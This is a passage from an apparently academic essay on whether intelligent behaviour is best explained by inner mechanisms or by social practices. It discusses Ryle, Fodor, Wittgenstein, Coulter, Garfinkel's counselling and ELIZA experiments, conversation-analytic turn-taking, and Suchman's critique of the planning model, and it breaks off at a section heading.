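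Her other objection is better. Someone who consults a recipe can misread it or apply it to the wrong dish. When engineers build a rule into a circuit, the circuit can break down but can't make these errors, so Tanney doubts that it follows a rule at all. She credits the designer, who decided what the rule was and how to apply it.

Fodor also accused Ryle of confusing two ways of answering the same question. His example is the question of what makes the American cereal slogan "Wheaties is the breakfast of champions" true. A conceptual answer is that a fair number of champions eat Wheaties, which is what it takes for the slogan to be true. A causal answer might mention the vitamins in the cereal. The conceptual answer doesn't make the causal one wrong or unnecessary. In the same way, Ryle may be right that the clown's fall is clever because of how and when he does it, but a psychologist can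 still ask what in the clown enables him to fall that way.

Tanney answers that the champions may eat Wheaties because the manufacturer pays them, in which case the chemistry of the flakes is irrelevant. Likewise, analysing a penny's metal would not reveal why it can buy things. She is right that a causal question about a thing cannot always be answered by looking inside it. But payment is a causal explanation too, and one could test it by stopping the payments and seeing whether the champions still eat Wheaties. Fodor's distinction therefore still holds, though it does not guarantee that the cause he is looking for is in the head.

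### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Tanney's doubt about circuits goes back to Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, he describes a pupil who has learned to write out a series by adding two each time. The pupil does well as far as 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. The teacher is sure that the pupil should have written 1,002, but what makes that the correct continuation of what he learned? It cannot just be that he had the words "add two" in mind, because he may have taken them to mean adding two up to 1,000 and four after that. The argument runs:

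1. A person can follow a rule only if getting it right differs from merely seeming to get it right.
2. Anything that the person has in mind, such as a formula, a picture or a feeling of having understood, fits more than one way of going on.
3. A further thought about how to apply the formula would also fit more than one way of going on.
4. So nothing that the person has in mind is enough to fix which way is correct.

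Wittgenstein proposes instead that people learn rules through training, use them in shared customs and correct one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle shared Wittgenstein's concern to give rules a more modest place in explanation.

Causes alone do not separate correct answers from mistakes. If a faulty calculator prints 1,004 after 1,000, its wiring explains this result as completely as a sound calculator's wiring explains 1,002, and someone has to know what adding two is to call either one faulty. The argument therefore survives the objection that the rule is in the pupil's brain, as a state that needs no interpretation because it simply causes him to write 1,002. But agreement between people has a similar weakness, since everyone in a market can miscount and their past practice covers only a finite number of sums. And even if the argument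 is right about correctness, something in the pupil's brain may explain why he wrote 1,004.

Coulter uses a related argument of Wittgenstein's against Fodor. If someone named an experience that nobody else could ever check, there would be no difference between using the name correctly and only thinking one has, and therefore no rule for using it. Coulter concludes that Fodor's unconscious language of thought is not a language. But Wittgenstein's argument concerns a speaker who tries to set up a rule, and on Fodor's theory nobody sets up or learns the inner language, because it is innate. Fodor still has to explain what gives the inner symbols their meaning. Tanney adds that Fodor assumes, but does not show, that learning English requires an inner language.

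### Whether brains can think

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to the way scientists write about the brain. Scientists often write that the brain decides, believes or remembers. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after the study of parts and wholes, because it gives to a part what belongs only to the whole person. Their reasoning is roughly this:

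1. People learn to use words such as "decide" and "remember" by what a creature says and does.
2. Brains do not say or do such things. A vendor can hesitate over a price or apologise for a mistake, but a brain can't.
3. So nothing would count as a brain's deciding, or as its failing to decide, and the statement that it decided has no clear sense.
4. So nobody explains a person's decision by saying that the brain decided.

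Coulter agrees, observing that nobody thinks brains ride bicycles, though nobody could ride one without a brain. In his view, the brain transforms energy and so enables people to handle information. For example, the lens of the eye casts an upside-down image on the retina, and some theorists have asked how the brain turns it the right way up. Coulter replies that the brain receives light energy rather than a picture. Nobody inside is looking at the image, so nothing has to turn it over. The argument is useful here because it saves researchers from searching for an unnecessary process.

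The argument works less well against technical terms. Engineers say that a change machine has a memory, meaning a part whose state lasts and affects later steps, without suggesting that the machine recalls its past. Coulter himself allows people to say that a computer understands, so long as they realise that they have changed the rules for using the word. Neuroscientists can likewise use "represents" or "decides" in a technical sense if they say what they mean. They make a mistake when they go back to the ordinary meaning to draw a conclusion about the person.

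In experiments on voluntary movement, researchers asked people to flex a finger whenever they liked, and recorded an electrical build-up in the brain before the movement. Some took the build-up to be an act of will. Coulter objects that the participants were carrying out an instruction, and that people do many things freely without choosing between alternatives. The build-up may help to cause the movement, but the recording alone doesn't show that it is a decision.

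### Rules, recognition and memory

Coulter's other theses concern particular explanations in cognitive science. He begins by distinguishing three kinds of rule, using Polanyi's formula for how cyclists keep their balance.

People can follow a rule only if they know it, as a learner knows the rule to look behind before turning. A constitutive rule defines what counts as a particular action. For example, someone has cornered on a bicycle if they leaned over, got round the corner without falling and kept going, and an onlooker can see this without knowing any physics. A third kind of rule, such as Polanyi's formula, merely fits what people do. Coulter accuses cognitivists of finding a formula of this kind and then supposing that people's brains follow it.

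Fodor thinks that a representation of a rule can be among the causes of what people do, even if they are unaware of it. This is the case that interests him most, and Coulter's classification has no place for it. Planets are different, because they move in accordance with Kepler's laws without encoding them. A calculator running a stored program does contain a rule that helps cause its behaviour. Coulter is right that the fit of a formula to a cyclist's movements does not show whether the cyclist is more like the calculator or the planet, but researchers could find out by other means.

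Coulter also argues that understanding and recognising are achievements, a term he takes from Ryle. Running is a process that takes time, while winning is something a runner has or hasn't done at the end. Similarly, he argues, a person can spend an hour trying to understand a sentence, but understanding it is not a further activity. People show that they have understood the sentence by what they can then do, such as answer a question about it or act on it correctly. They can believe that they have understood when they haven't, so no inner experience guarantees understanding.

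Cognitive scientists often explain recognition as a search through stored descriptions for one that matches what the person sees. Coulter calls this explanation circular, because the person would first have to recognise the match. He also thinks the general question "How do we recognise things?" makes no sense, whereas "How did you recognise her in the crowd?" has an ordinary answer, perhaps that she was wearing her red coat.

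The charge of circularity is Ryle's regress again, and Fodor's answer works here too. A ticket barrier compares a code with a stored list without recognising anything. A process could also still explain recognition even though recognition is an achievement. Winning is not a process in the runner's legs, but a good explanation of the win may well describe what the legs did. Coulter's distinction matters more to an experimenter who has found a matching process and wants to say that it *is* recognition. The process counts as recognition only if its result is correct, which depends on who was actually in the crowd.

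Coulter begins his thesis about memory by asking how memories are counted. If the mango vendor tells her sister about a day at the market, she might be recounting one memory of a bad day, or separate memories of the rain, the broken scales and the rude customer. Coulter says the number depends on why she is telling the story and to whom, since people usually leave out what their listeners already know. Brains do not tell stories to anyone, so they have no way of dividing memories up like this. He concludes that it is incoherent to suppose that a brain stores and retrieves memories.

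He adds that remembering takes many forms. Someone who reaches into their left pocket for the car keys shows that they remember where the keys are, even if they said or thought no words.

These are good reasons not to expect one stored record for each memory, but not good reasons to deny that the brain stores anything. People can write several different reports from one set of accounts, depending on who asks, but nobody can write any of them if the accounts burn. Coulter also supposes that storage theorists must picture memories as strings of letters and numbers, but only some do. Bermúdez (2006), in *Philosophy of Psychology*, describes neural network models that reach a memory through part of its content instead of looking it up at an address. When damaged, these models get gradually worse, as human memory often does, rather than failing suddenly.

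### Whether machines can think

Coulter and three colleagues, including Wes Sharrock, had already applied this kind of analysis to machines in *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (Button, Coulter and colleagues, 1995). They use the methods of Ryle and Wittgenstein to criticise theories ranging from Turing's test to computational linguistics. They treat whether a machine can think or understand, in the ordinary senses of those words, as a question first about the words and only then about engineering. They examine Fodor's language of thought in the same way, and trace modern ideas of the mind back to Descartes.

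In the later theses, Coulter uses an example from Sharrock to explain why a program that succeeds at a task does not establish how people do it. A man may sort his letters mechanically, as the Post Office does, but nobody would study him to find out how the Post Office works. Coulter thinks cognitivists make this mistake when they treat a successful program as a description of how people do the same task. His own examples were SHRDLU, which carried out typed commands about toy blocks, and SOAR, a program for general problem-solving, both of which he called considerable achievements.

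The example is a good objection to inferring a process from a result, but a weaker one when researchers compare processes directly. If the man and the Post Office made the same mistakes with the same badly written addresses, and took longer over the same letters, that would be evidence that they read addresses in a similar way. The man still wouldn't be a postal service, because a postal service needs customers, stamps and a duty to deliver.

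This case against thinking machines rests on what words mean, so no improvement in what machines can do would refute it directly. But people change how they use words. If most speakers came to say without hesitation that a machine understood them, Button and colleagues could still point out that "understand" had acquired a new use, but they could not say that the speakers were wrong.

### Persons and their parts

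Dennett studied with Ryle, and in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) he tried to keep Ryle's insight without giving up the science of the brain. In a passage that Bermúdez reprints, Dennett describes someone who pulls her hand away from a hot stove and, when asked why, says that it hurt. If asked how she knew that it hurt, or how she knew which finger it was, she can only say that she could just tell. She didn't do anything to find out, so she has no method to describe. Dennett says that explanation in terms of persons and their sensations stops there.

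To learn more, we have to turn from the person to the brain and nerves, which Dennett calls the subpersonal level. Signals travel in from the finger and out to the muscles, and they easily override whatever else the brain is doing. But Dennett insists that this is no longer an explanation of pain, because nerves don't feel pain. He credits Ryle and Wittgenstein with teaching philosophers not to mix the two levels, but thinks some of their followers wrongly concluded that the personal level is the only one. If there are two levels, somebody has to work out how they are related.

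Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this early view, which she says Dennett later abandoned. She contrasts persons with gases. Physicists explain a gas's pressure and temperature by laws, and then again by the motion of its molecules, but she expects no such second explanation for what people do for reasons. If a woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, we already understand what difference her thought made, since she would have taken another bus if she had thought otherwise. Her reason explains the action by showing that it was sensible, and a description of nerve signals contains nothing about what is sensible.

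Hornsby is persuasive about reasons, but the personal and subpersonal levels are not as separate as Dennett's early work suggests. When a dentist injects an anaesthetic, the patient's tooth stops hurting because the drug blocks the nerve. This is an ordinary subpersonal explanation of a fact about a person. A blow to the head can also explain why a vendor no longer gives the right change, although it cannot show that her mistakes were reasonable.

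### Do the two sides answer the same question?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative. The question usually leaves these alternatives, which he called the contrast class, unstated, and they depend on the context. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel (not Harold Garfinkel). A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. The story is apocryphal, as the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes, but it shows how a true answer can miss the question.

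Hilary Putnam's example of a peg concerns how much detail an explanation needs. A square peg with one-inch sides will not go through a round hole one inch across, because the peg's diagonal is √2 inches, or about 1.41. This explains the failure whether the peg is wood or steel. One could in principle also calculate the failure from the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, but the calculation would obscure the relevant geometry. Putnam thought that such a calculation would be a bad explanation, if it was one at all. The geometric explanation, however, works only if the peg is rigid. A peg of soft butter would squeeze through, and to explain why wood keeps its shape when butter does not, we need to know how their molecules hold together.

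Both examples support explanatory pluralism, the view that a single event can have several good explanations, none of which makes the others unnecessary. Applied to the vendor, who gave back 6.60 from a ten, they yield several questions:

| Question about the vendor | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|
| Why did she hand over 6.60 rather than 5.60? | How she worked out or counted the change, including any correction by the customer |
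| Why was the handover change rather than a gift? | The sale, the price and the customs of buying and selling |
| Why can she still give change when her brother, since his stroke, can't? | Differences between their brains |
| Why does she count into the customer's palm rather than hand over a closed fist? | What she has learned, and what lets the customer check |

Much of the disagreement between Coulter and the cognitive scientists arises because they are answering different questions in this list. He mostly wants to know what makes an action the action it is, and they mostly want to know what enables a person to perform it. Their answers are compatible, since the sale can make handing over the money an act of giving change while the vendor's brain enables her to count it. A contrast fixes only what someone is asking, so reconciling views this way doesn't guarantee that every theory, however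 silly, correctly answers some question. If Sutton had robbed banks because he liked the architecture, his famous reply would have been false even as an answer to his own question.

Some explanations of the same contrast still conflict because they cannot both be true, and an experiment can often show which is false. If one psychologist says that the vendor subtracted in her head and another says that she only counted aloud, stopping her from counting aloud would help to decide between them. An account that includes both a mental sum and a check by the customer may be better than either.

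Explanations also conflict when someone claims that only their kind is possible, or that what the other side wants to explain does not exist. Coulter does this when he rules out stored memories, and so does a cognitivist who claims that recognising someone is nothing more than a matching process. Ryle and Fodor disagree more narrowly. Ryle used a regress argument to show that intelligent action doesn't always need a prior act of intelligent thought. This doesn't settle whether people in fact think by means of unconscious computation, as Fodor claimed.

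Claims about what counts as understanding, remembering or giving change need evidence too, but philosophers have often relied on their own sense of how people talk. Miller and Grimwood point out in *Mountains, Cones and Dilemmas of Context* that J. L. Austin, a leading philosopher of ordinary language, used only invented examples. An invented remark has only the context its author gives it, while people in a real conversation have to work out what matters as they go along. Ethnomethodologists, who learned much from Austin and Ryle, study what people actually say and do.

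## How ethnomethodology describes an activity

Ethnomethodologists take something people manage to do together, such as queueing or giving advice, and try to show how they do it. Dourish and Button (1998), in *On "Technomethodology"*, trace this aim to Garfinkel's disagreement with Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, whose basic principle for the discipline was that social facts are objectively real. Garfinkel wanted to study how people produce this reality. For example, people at a bus stop can see where the queue ends only because those in it stand in a way that shows it.

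### From a setting to an analysis

Ethnomethodology has no official procedure. In a typical study, the researcher chooses a setting, learns to do what its members do, records them, transcribes the recording, and uses its details to show how the participants made their actions recognisable to one another.

When everything goes well, people rarely notice the methods they use. Garfinkel therefore looked for settings where things went wrong, or made them go wrong himself. A researcher studying how people give change might learn more from a new vendor's first morning, or from a tourist with unfamiliar coins, than from a stall where everybody knows the routine.

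Garfinkel also required researchers to share the competence of the people they study, a requirement he called unique adequacy. Crabtree (2026), in *How to Analyse Interviews*, writes that the analyst should be in a "concerted competence of methods" with members. Studying ordinary conversation takes no special training, because the competence it requires is mastery of a natural language, which most adults have. Surgery would take much longer to learn, but without that competence a researcher can't tell a slip from a clever shortcut and will describe both as hand movements. A stricter form of unique adequacy also rules out methods of analysis from outside the setting.

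If researchers relied on competence alone, readers would have to take their word for everything, as Austin's readers did. A recording lets readers check what the researchers say. It also keeps details that nobody remembers afterwards, such as a half-second delay before an answer. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) drew on about six years of work with tape recordings. Its approach, conversation analysis, grew out of ethnomethodology and studies how talk is organised turn by turn.

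Ethnomethodologists' transcripts record much more than the words. A number in brackets gives the length of a silence in tenths of a second. A square bracket shows where one person starts talking over another, colons show a stretched sound, and an equals sign shows that there is no gap between one piece of talk and the next. These details matter because the participants can hear them too. For example, a long pause before a friend says "yes" to an invitation may be a sign that the friend won't come.

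The analysis then has to deal with indexicality, which means that what words or actions mean depends on the occasion of their use. Schegloff, in *To Searle on Conversation*, gives the example of someone who asks at home, "Y'want some nuts, babe?" "Babe" could be the speaker's husband or daughter. The husband has already had some nuts, so the speaker would have asked him about "some more nuts", and the daughter can tell that it is her turn to answer. Garfinkel and Sacks thought that people couldn't talk without indexicality, and studied how they use it. Many philosophers and social scientists have instead treated it as a defect and tried to replace indexical expressions with precise ones.

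Social scientists often sort recorded talk into categories, or codes, before they analyse it. Crabtree cites the ethnomethodologist Michael Lynch, who objects that coding "misses the phenomenon". For example, a researcher who codes every "hello" as a greeting will miscode one spoken into a dead telephone. Dourish and Button point out that "hello" can also express surprise or derision, and that listeners tell which is meant from its place in the conversation.

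People therefore have to act in ways that let others see what they are doing. Garfinkel called this property of actions accountability. An action is accountable if others can observe it and report what it was. Dourish and Button warn that the word does not refer to blame. The mango vendor's counting is accountable because, by counting aloud, she both gives the customer the right change and shows that she is doing so.

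Sacks and colleagues work out what participants took an action to be by looking at what they did next. Suppose the vendor says to a customer, "You're eating it here?" If he answers, "No, at home," he has treated her words as a question, but if he answers, "Sorry, I'll pay first," he has treated them as a complaint. The vendor can then correct him if he is wrong. This is good evidence because it comes from the participants and anyone with the recording can inspect it, but it reveals only the understanding that people display. Garfinkel noticed that people often let something unclear pass in the hope that it will make sense later, so a smooth reply does not prove that the person replying understood.

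### The yes–no counselling experiment

*Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), a 1959 conference paper published in full only after Garfinkel's death, reports an experiment on how people find sense in what others say. Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that the psychiatry department was exploring new ways to give advice about personal problems. Each student described a serious problem over an intercom to a supposed trainee counsellor in the next room, and then asked about ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments in private.

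The counsellor was really an experimenter, and his answers had nothing to do with the questions. Half the answers were yes and half were no, in an order Garfinkel had fixed beforehand with a table of random numbers.

One student, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep dating a girl who was not, given that his father seemed to dislike it. The counsellor answered no. The student then asked whether he should keep dating her if his father said yes but didn't mean it, and the counsellor answered yes. This surprised the student, but he decided that the counsellor probably didn't know what his father was like. He said afterwards that the answers "had a lot of meaning to me".

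Another student was struggling with physics. The counsellor told him that he could get a degree, then that he couldn't, then that he should leave university. Finally, the counsellor said he would get a commission in the Air Force, although the student had just said that this normally required a degree. The student concluded that he should leave and take the commission, though he did not know how. He also concluded that he had never needed a degree to become an inventor.

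All ten students got through the session and could summarise the advice they had received. When an answer did not fit, they reinterpreted their question, waited for later answers to clear things up, or supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind. They also attributed their own words to him. The physics student asked whether he should come to the university every evening to study, heard "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. A few students suspected a trick, but they then tended to hear the answers as signs of deceit and found it very hard to think of them as unrelated to their questions.

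Garfinkel said the students were using the documentary method of interpretation, a phrase he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person using this method treats something they see or hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, and uses what they already know of the pattern to interpret the evidence. The first student took each answer as a sign of the counsellor's opinion of his family, and used his idea of that opinion to work out what each answer meant. Garfinkel argued that sociologists use the same method when they interpret a questionnaire.

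The experiment bears on whether to explain intelligent behaviour by internal mechanisms or by practices, because the mechanism that produced the answers is completely known. It was a table of random numbers, and studying the table would not explain why the answers sounded like advice. Explaining that requires looking at what the students did with the answers, including what they took for granted about fathers, degrees and counsellors.

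Garfinkel's experiment doesn't show that internal mechanisms are irrelevant. The students' brains were at work too, and a psychologist could reasonably treat the documentary method as a hypothesis about how people make inferences. Garfinkel's evidence even included comments the students made alone into a tape recorder, much like the think-aloud records Newell and Simon used. The experiment also doesn't show that the source of advice never matters. A real counsellor's answers depend on the client's situation, which is presumably why they are worth paying for. With ten students and no comparison group, the experiment shows that people can find coherent advice where there is none, but not how often they do so or how far they would act on it.

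### ELIZA, LYRIC and the trust conditions

Garfinkel had been running yes–no experiments since 1946, so it is easy to see why ELIZA, the keyword-matching program Suchman later discussed, appealed to him. He wrote in a 1966 grant proposal that the researcher has access to the rules governing such a machine's side of a conversation. If a user finds more in the exchange than those rules account for, the researcher can study how the user did it. In 1967 and 1968, Garfinkel worked on ELIZA at Harvard with several of Weizenbaum's collaborators.

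Garfinkel thought that people who felt that ELIZA understood them were doing what they do in any conversation, whereas Weizenbaum thought they were deluded. Garfinkel compared ELIZA to one violinist in a duet. Knowing exactly what notes that violinist plays does not tell you what the duet sounds like until the other violinist joins in.

Garfinkel had already described what people rely on in such a conversation, which he called the trust conditions. Each participant assumes that the others are keeping to the same expectations, and that the others assume the same in return. Everyone also treats everyone else as competent until they show otherwise. The expectations are flexible, so people let unclear remarks pass for a while and understand every agreement to include an unspoken "et cetera" for cases nobody foresaw. ELIZA could not meet these conditions, and Garfinkel thought the extra work this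 left to its users helped make the conversation feel genuine. ELIZA's best-known script, which imitated a psychotherapist, made that work easier because people expect a therapist to ask questions and avoid answering them.

Back in Los Angeles, Garfinkel began using LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed in 1966 for teaching physics and mathematics. He and a student, William Korn, adapted scripts for it and tried it out in early 1969. One script answered "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", even in a sentence about problems with a mother. The replies from two others were partly random, like the counsellor's.

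In several of these sessions, Garfinkel tried to make the machine fail. In one, he typed hesitations, such as "uh" and "well" followed by long rows of dots, and then said that he was thinking about what to say. The session ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN". Korn typed the words of a Beatles song into the program until it replied that it had to return control to its supervisor.

Garfinkel tried to break LYRIC to find out what a conversation depends on, whereas a programmer would have done so to mend the program. He thought that people notice what a conversation depends on only when it is missing. Someone who pauses in company does not have to announce it, because the others can hear the pause and usually wait. LYRIC could not detect pauses, so Garfinkel had to type his hesitations, and the program could not treat them as hesitations.

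The Los Angeles work is suggestive, but there are records of only fifteen sessions, often with Garfinkel or Korn at the keyboard. The work seems to have stopped when a grant application failed. A crash also directly shows only what the programmers had failed to provide for. To learn what users expected of LYRIC, Garfinkel would have needed more users who did not know what he was looking for.

### The rules for taking turns

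Sacks, who had worked closely with Garfinkel, looked for order in ordinary conversations without disrupting them. He and his colleagues began with facts that can be heard in any recording. Usually one person talks at a time, overlaps are common but short, and the next speaker often starts without a gap, although nobody has decided in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long.

Their explanation depends on two things. Speakers build turns out of units, such as words, phrases and sentences, and listeners can usually tell roughly where a unit will end before it does. Speakers also have ways of choosing who speaks next, such as putting a question to someone by name. At the first point where the current speaker's turn could end, the following procedure applies:

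1. If the speaker has selected someone, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue, but does not have to.
4. If the speaker continues, the procedure starts again from step 1 at the next point where the turn could end, and so on until someone else takes over.

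Suppose the mango vendor is serving Ana, who has come with her brother Leo. The vendor says, "Hot today." Neither answers, so the vendor asks, "Ana, do you want a bag?" Ana says, "No thanks," and Leo says, "I'll have one."

| Where the turn could end | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| After "Hot today" | The vendor has selected nobody and nobody else starts, so she continues | 3 |
| After "do you want a bag?" | The procedure starts again, and the vendor has now selected Ana, who must answer | 4, then 1 |
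| After "No thanks" | Ana has selected nobody, so Leo can start, and he gets the turn | 2 |

The rules also give silences different meanings. A second of silence after the question would be attributed to Ana, and the vendor might wonder whether she had heard, whereas the same silence after "Hot today" would not be attributed to anyone in particular.

The philosopher John Searle thought these turn-taking rules had little content. He paraphrased them as the claim that a speaker can pick the next speaker, fall silent or keep talking, and that the same choices come up again at the next pause. He also denied that they are rules, arguing that something is a rule only if people act as they do *because* it is the rule.

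Schegloff replied that Searle had overlooked the most important part, since the places where a turn could end are mostly not pauses. In one recording, an old man says that the funfair changed the park an awful lot, didn't it. Another speaker, Parky, tries to come in after "changed it", stops when the old man continues, tries again after "lot", and succeeds after "didn't it". Each time, Parky starts where the sentence could have finished, although there is no silence. The turn-taking rules predict this, but Searle's paraphrase doesn't. Schegloff was happy to say "practice" instead of "rule", as long as Searle accepted that people take account of it as they speak.

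Searle's objection has some support within the practice-based camp. Coulter argues that a formula for balancing a bicycle can fit what cyclists do without their following it. The same might seem true of the turn-taking rules, since few speakers could state them. However, people treat departures from the turn-taking rules as faults, which they don't do with the cycling formula. Sacks and colleagues note that speakers complain about interruptions, say "excuse me", and break off when they find themselves talking at the same time as someone else. This is strong evidence that speakers recognise something like the rules, though it doesn't establish their exact wording.

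### Whether turn-taking is a mechanism

Sacks and colleagues write of "machinery" and "mechanisms", and their model fits the new mechanists' definition quite well. Its parts are the speakers and the units they build their turns from. The parts do things, such as selecting the next speaker, and their organisation produces a phenomenon, the orderly change of speakers. Researchers could also intervene on the mechanism, for example by editing the intonation of a sentence so that it seemed to end sooner. If listeners then came in sooner, the intonation would pass the first of Craver's two tests for a component.

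Unlike the sodium channel or the microprocessor, this mechanism isn't inside any one individual. The model is also incomplete, because Sacks and colleagues assume that listeners can foresee the end of a sentence but leave open how they do it, inviting linguists to find out. The answer would surely involve what happens in listeners' heads, so the turn-taking model gives cognitive scientists something definite to explain. It also explains features of conversation that could not be found by studying one person at a time.

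### Whether a computer could run the rules

If the rules are as definite as they look, it should be possible to program them. In 1990 several researchers, including Nigel Gilbert, Robin Wooffitt and Norman Fraser, described computer systems that used rules from conversation analysis. The sociologist Graham Button replied that this was a blind alley, because the rules of conversation are of a different kind from the rules in a program. Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, summarises Button's contrast:

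| Rules in a program | Rules of conversation |
|---|---|
| The program states them explicitly | Speakers typically do not represent them |
| They directly cause what the machine does | They do not cause what people do |
| The machine cannot violate them | They still apply when someone violates them |
| They have the force of mathematical laws | They have the force of social norms |

For example, there is a rule that you shake hands with someone you are introduced to. You can ignore it, but it still applies to you, and the other person may think you rude.

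Fraser and Wooffitt tried to answer this objection by adding higher-level rules that let a program break its conversational rules when there was reason to. Chapman replies that the program still cannot break the complete set of rules, and that nothing in it explains why breaking one would be rude. He thinks Button was right about the systems that existed then. But he thinks the difference may not matter to someone who only wants a program that is easier to use.

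But Chapman rejects Button's conclusion that computers cannot converse at all. He compares conversation to Ethernet, a system for connecting computers. Only one computer may transmit at a time, but none can tell when another is about to start, so messages sometimes collide. The computers detect the collision and resend their messages. In the systems he describes, no computer contains a statement of the rule against collisions, and the rule alone could not prevent them, yet it still applies when two computers break it. Ethernet therefore has the first three of the four properties in Button's right-hand column, but not the last, because computers do not find one another rude.

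This is a good reply to the claim that any computer must treat conversational rules as explicit instructions. Nobody writes turn-taking rules into today's language models either, so that part of Button's argument is less relevant to them. The part about social norms is harder to deal with. Chapman suggests that a program might be answerable to these norms if it could justify what it said, notice misunderstandings, and work out with the other party who was at fault. Studies of how people use AI systems can help to show whether they would then hold the program to those norms.

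### Description and explanation

Critics object that ethnomethodology describes what people do without explaining it. Chapman agrees that conversation analysts do not look for causes, and adds that they are not interested in what is in people's heads because it is irrelevant to their aims. Many ethnomethodologists would happily accept this. They reply that explaining how people give advice or take turns first requires a correct description of those activities, and that other researchers have usually skipped this step.

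The reply is right, but it understates how much the best work explains. The turn-taking rules also explain why overlaps are short and where they happen. Because the first to start gets the turn, people who want to speak start as early as they can, so they often overlap at places where a turn could end. The overlaps are short because the current speaker can stop at those places. By contrast, saying that people take turns because they have a practice of turn-taking only renames what needs explaining, as the "dormitive virtue" does.

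Ethnomethodologists also decline to say whether the participants are right. At a meeting in 1964 the sociologist Erving Goffman complained that if researchers only described people's methods, they would have to believe in witches. Garfinkel replied that they had better believe in them, or they were not doing their job. He meant that their job was to show how people come to treat someone as a witch, which does not require settling whether witches exist. This is a reasonable division of labour, but if people say that a witch shook their house, someone else still has to find out what shook it.

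A related objection is that close study of a few recordings cannot support general conclusions. Sacks and colleagues answer that their rules are "context-free", meaning that they are stated without reference to anyone's identity, topic or relationship. The rules are also sensitive to context, since who selects whom and how depends on all of these. Sacks and colleagues report that the rules held in their own recordings, and apparently in Thai and New Guinea creole conversations too, and invite readers to test them on others. EMCA Wiki's *Turn taking* describes the model as still widely accepted. Its weak point is frequency, because the 1974 paper says that one person "overwhelmingly" talks at a time but gives no counts, and researchers who distrust coding will find it hard to supply them.

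### Whether practices are hidden causes

In *The Social Theory of Practices*, the philosopher Stephen Turner (1994) attacks the idea that a practice is a tacit understanding shared by the members of a group. As Rouse, another philosopher of practices, summarises the charge, similar behaviour does not show that people have the same thing inside them, and nobody can say how a shared practice would cause anything or pass from one person to another. If Turner is right, critics of cognitivism face the same problem as the cognitivists, because the practice behind the vendor's counting is as hidden as any language of thought, and harder to locate. His targets include the rules of conversation analysis.

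Turner's alternative is habits, which each person forms separately. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), he says that people do not have "cookie cutter brains" that have downloaded the same program. He says that people who play baseball together develop habits from playing, and that the objects and performances they can all see hold the game together without a common mental state.

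Ethnomethodologists can accept most of this. The vendor and her customer may have learned to count in different ways, and one may think in words and the other in pictures. They can still complete the sale, because both can hear the count. Garfinkel's students likewise carried on as though they shared an understanding with the counsellor, who had none. Participants need a way to notice and repair differences, and researchers can observe them doing this.

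The reply works only for researchers who do not treat practices as causes. Ylikoski (2003), in *Explaining Practices*, concludes that Turner's arguments succeed against the common use of practices to explain behaviour, but that there are plenty of legitimate uses that don't claim to explain anything. Ethnomethodologists sometimes come close to the use Turner criticises. Dourish and Button, for instance, say that competent members rely on "what everyone knows that everyone knows". Turner has no objection if that phrase describes what people display and hold one another to. But if it refers to a stock of knowledge inside every member that produces their behaviour, he can fairly ask how it got there. A vendor's daughter who learns to count out change by watching her mother does not receive a copy of her mother's practice, and explaining what she does acquire is partly a job for psychologists.

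## Plans, action and the photocopier study

A plan is the most familiar internal mechanism that a psychologist might use to explain what a person does. On this view, the vendor's daughter learns a plan for giving change and then carries it out. Many artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s held a theory of this kind, which Suchman calls the planning model. She filmed people using a machine whose designers had relied on it.

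### The planning model

According to the planning model, to act is to solve a problem. A person is in one state, wants to be in another, and looks for a series of actions that leads from the first to the second. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, a vendor must know the price before giving change, and afterwards the customer has the money due.

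In the mid-1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began work on Shakey, a robot intended to move objects between rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal, found an action that would achieve it, and turned that action's preconditions into new goals. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot must first be beside the box, and to get there it must first cross the room. The program worked backwards in this way until it reached the robot's current situation. A second program, PLANEX, then kept track of the plan. It treated every move as completed, added a margin of error to its record of the robot's position, and triggered a camera only when that margin had grown too large.

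In 1960 George Miller and two colleagues wrote that a plan is to an organism essentially what a program is to a computer, and that it controls the order in which the organism does things. Suchman complains that later writers shift between this claim about the mechanism behind behaviour and a weaker one, that plans are only a convenient way for researchers to describe what people do.

The planning model also covers how people understand one another. An observer watches what someone does and infers the plan behind it. The computer scientist James Allen pointed out that people turn on lights by flipping a switch, by tightening a loose bulb or, in an old house, by hitting the wall. The action can't be defined by a list of movements, so the observer has to work out what effect the person wants. Researchers extended this to conversation by treating a question as one step in the speaker's plan.

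Suchman answers with an example from the linguist John Gumperz. A secretary asks a colleague whether she will be there for ten minutes, and the colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break. The colleague has obviously recognised the plan, but it is hard to find a rule that explains how. A general rule that questions can be requests doesn't mention breaks, and a rule about secretaries and break times would be useless almost everywhere else. Saying that the colleague recognised the plan therefore only restates what happened. This is a fair complaint about the theories of the time, though a better theory of how people draw such inferences would also answer it.

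Her other objection is that people often act on purpose without having planned to, as when a driver brakes because a child runs into the road. A defender of the planning view could reply that the driver made a very quick plan without noticing, but then it is hard to say why a reflex is not planned as well.

### The copier and its help system

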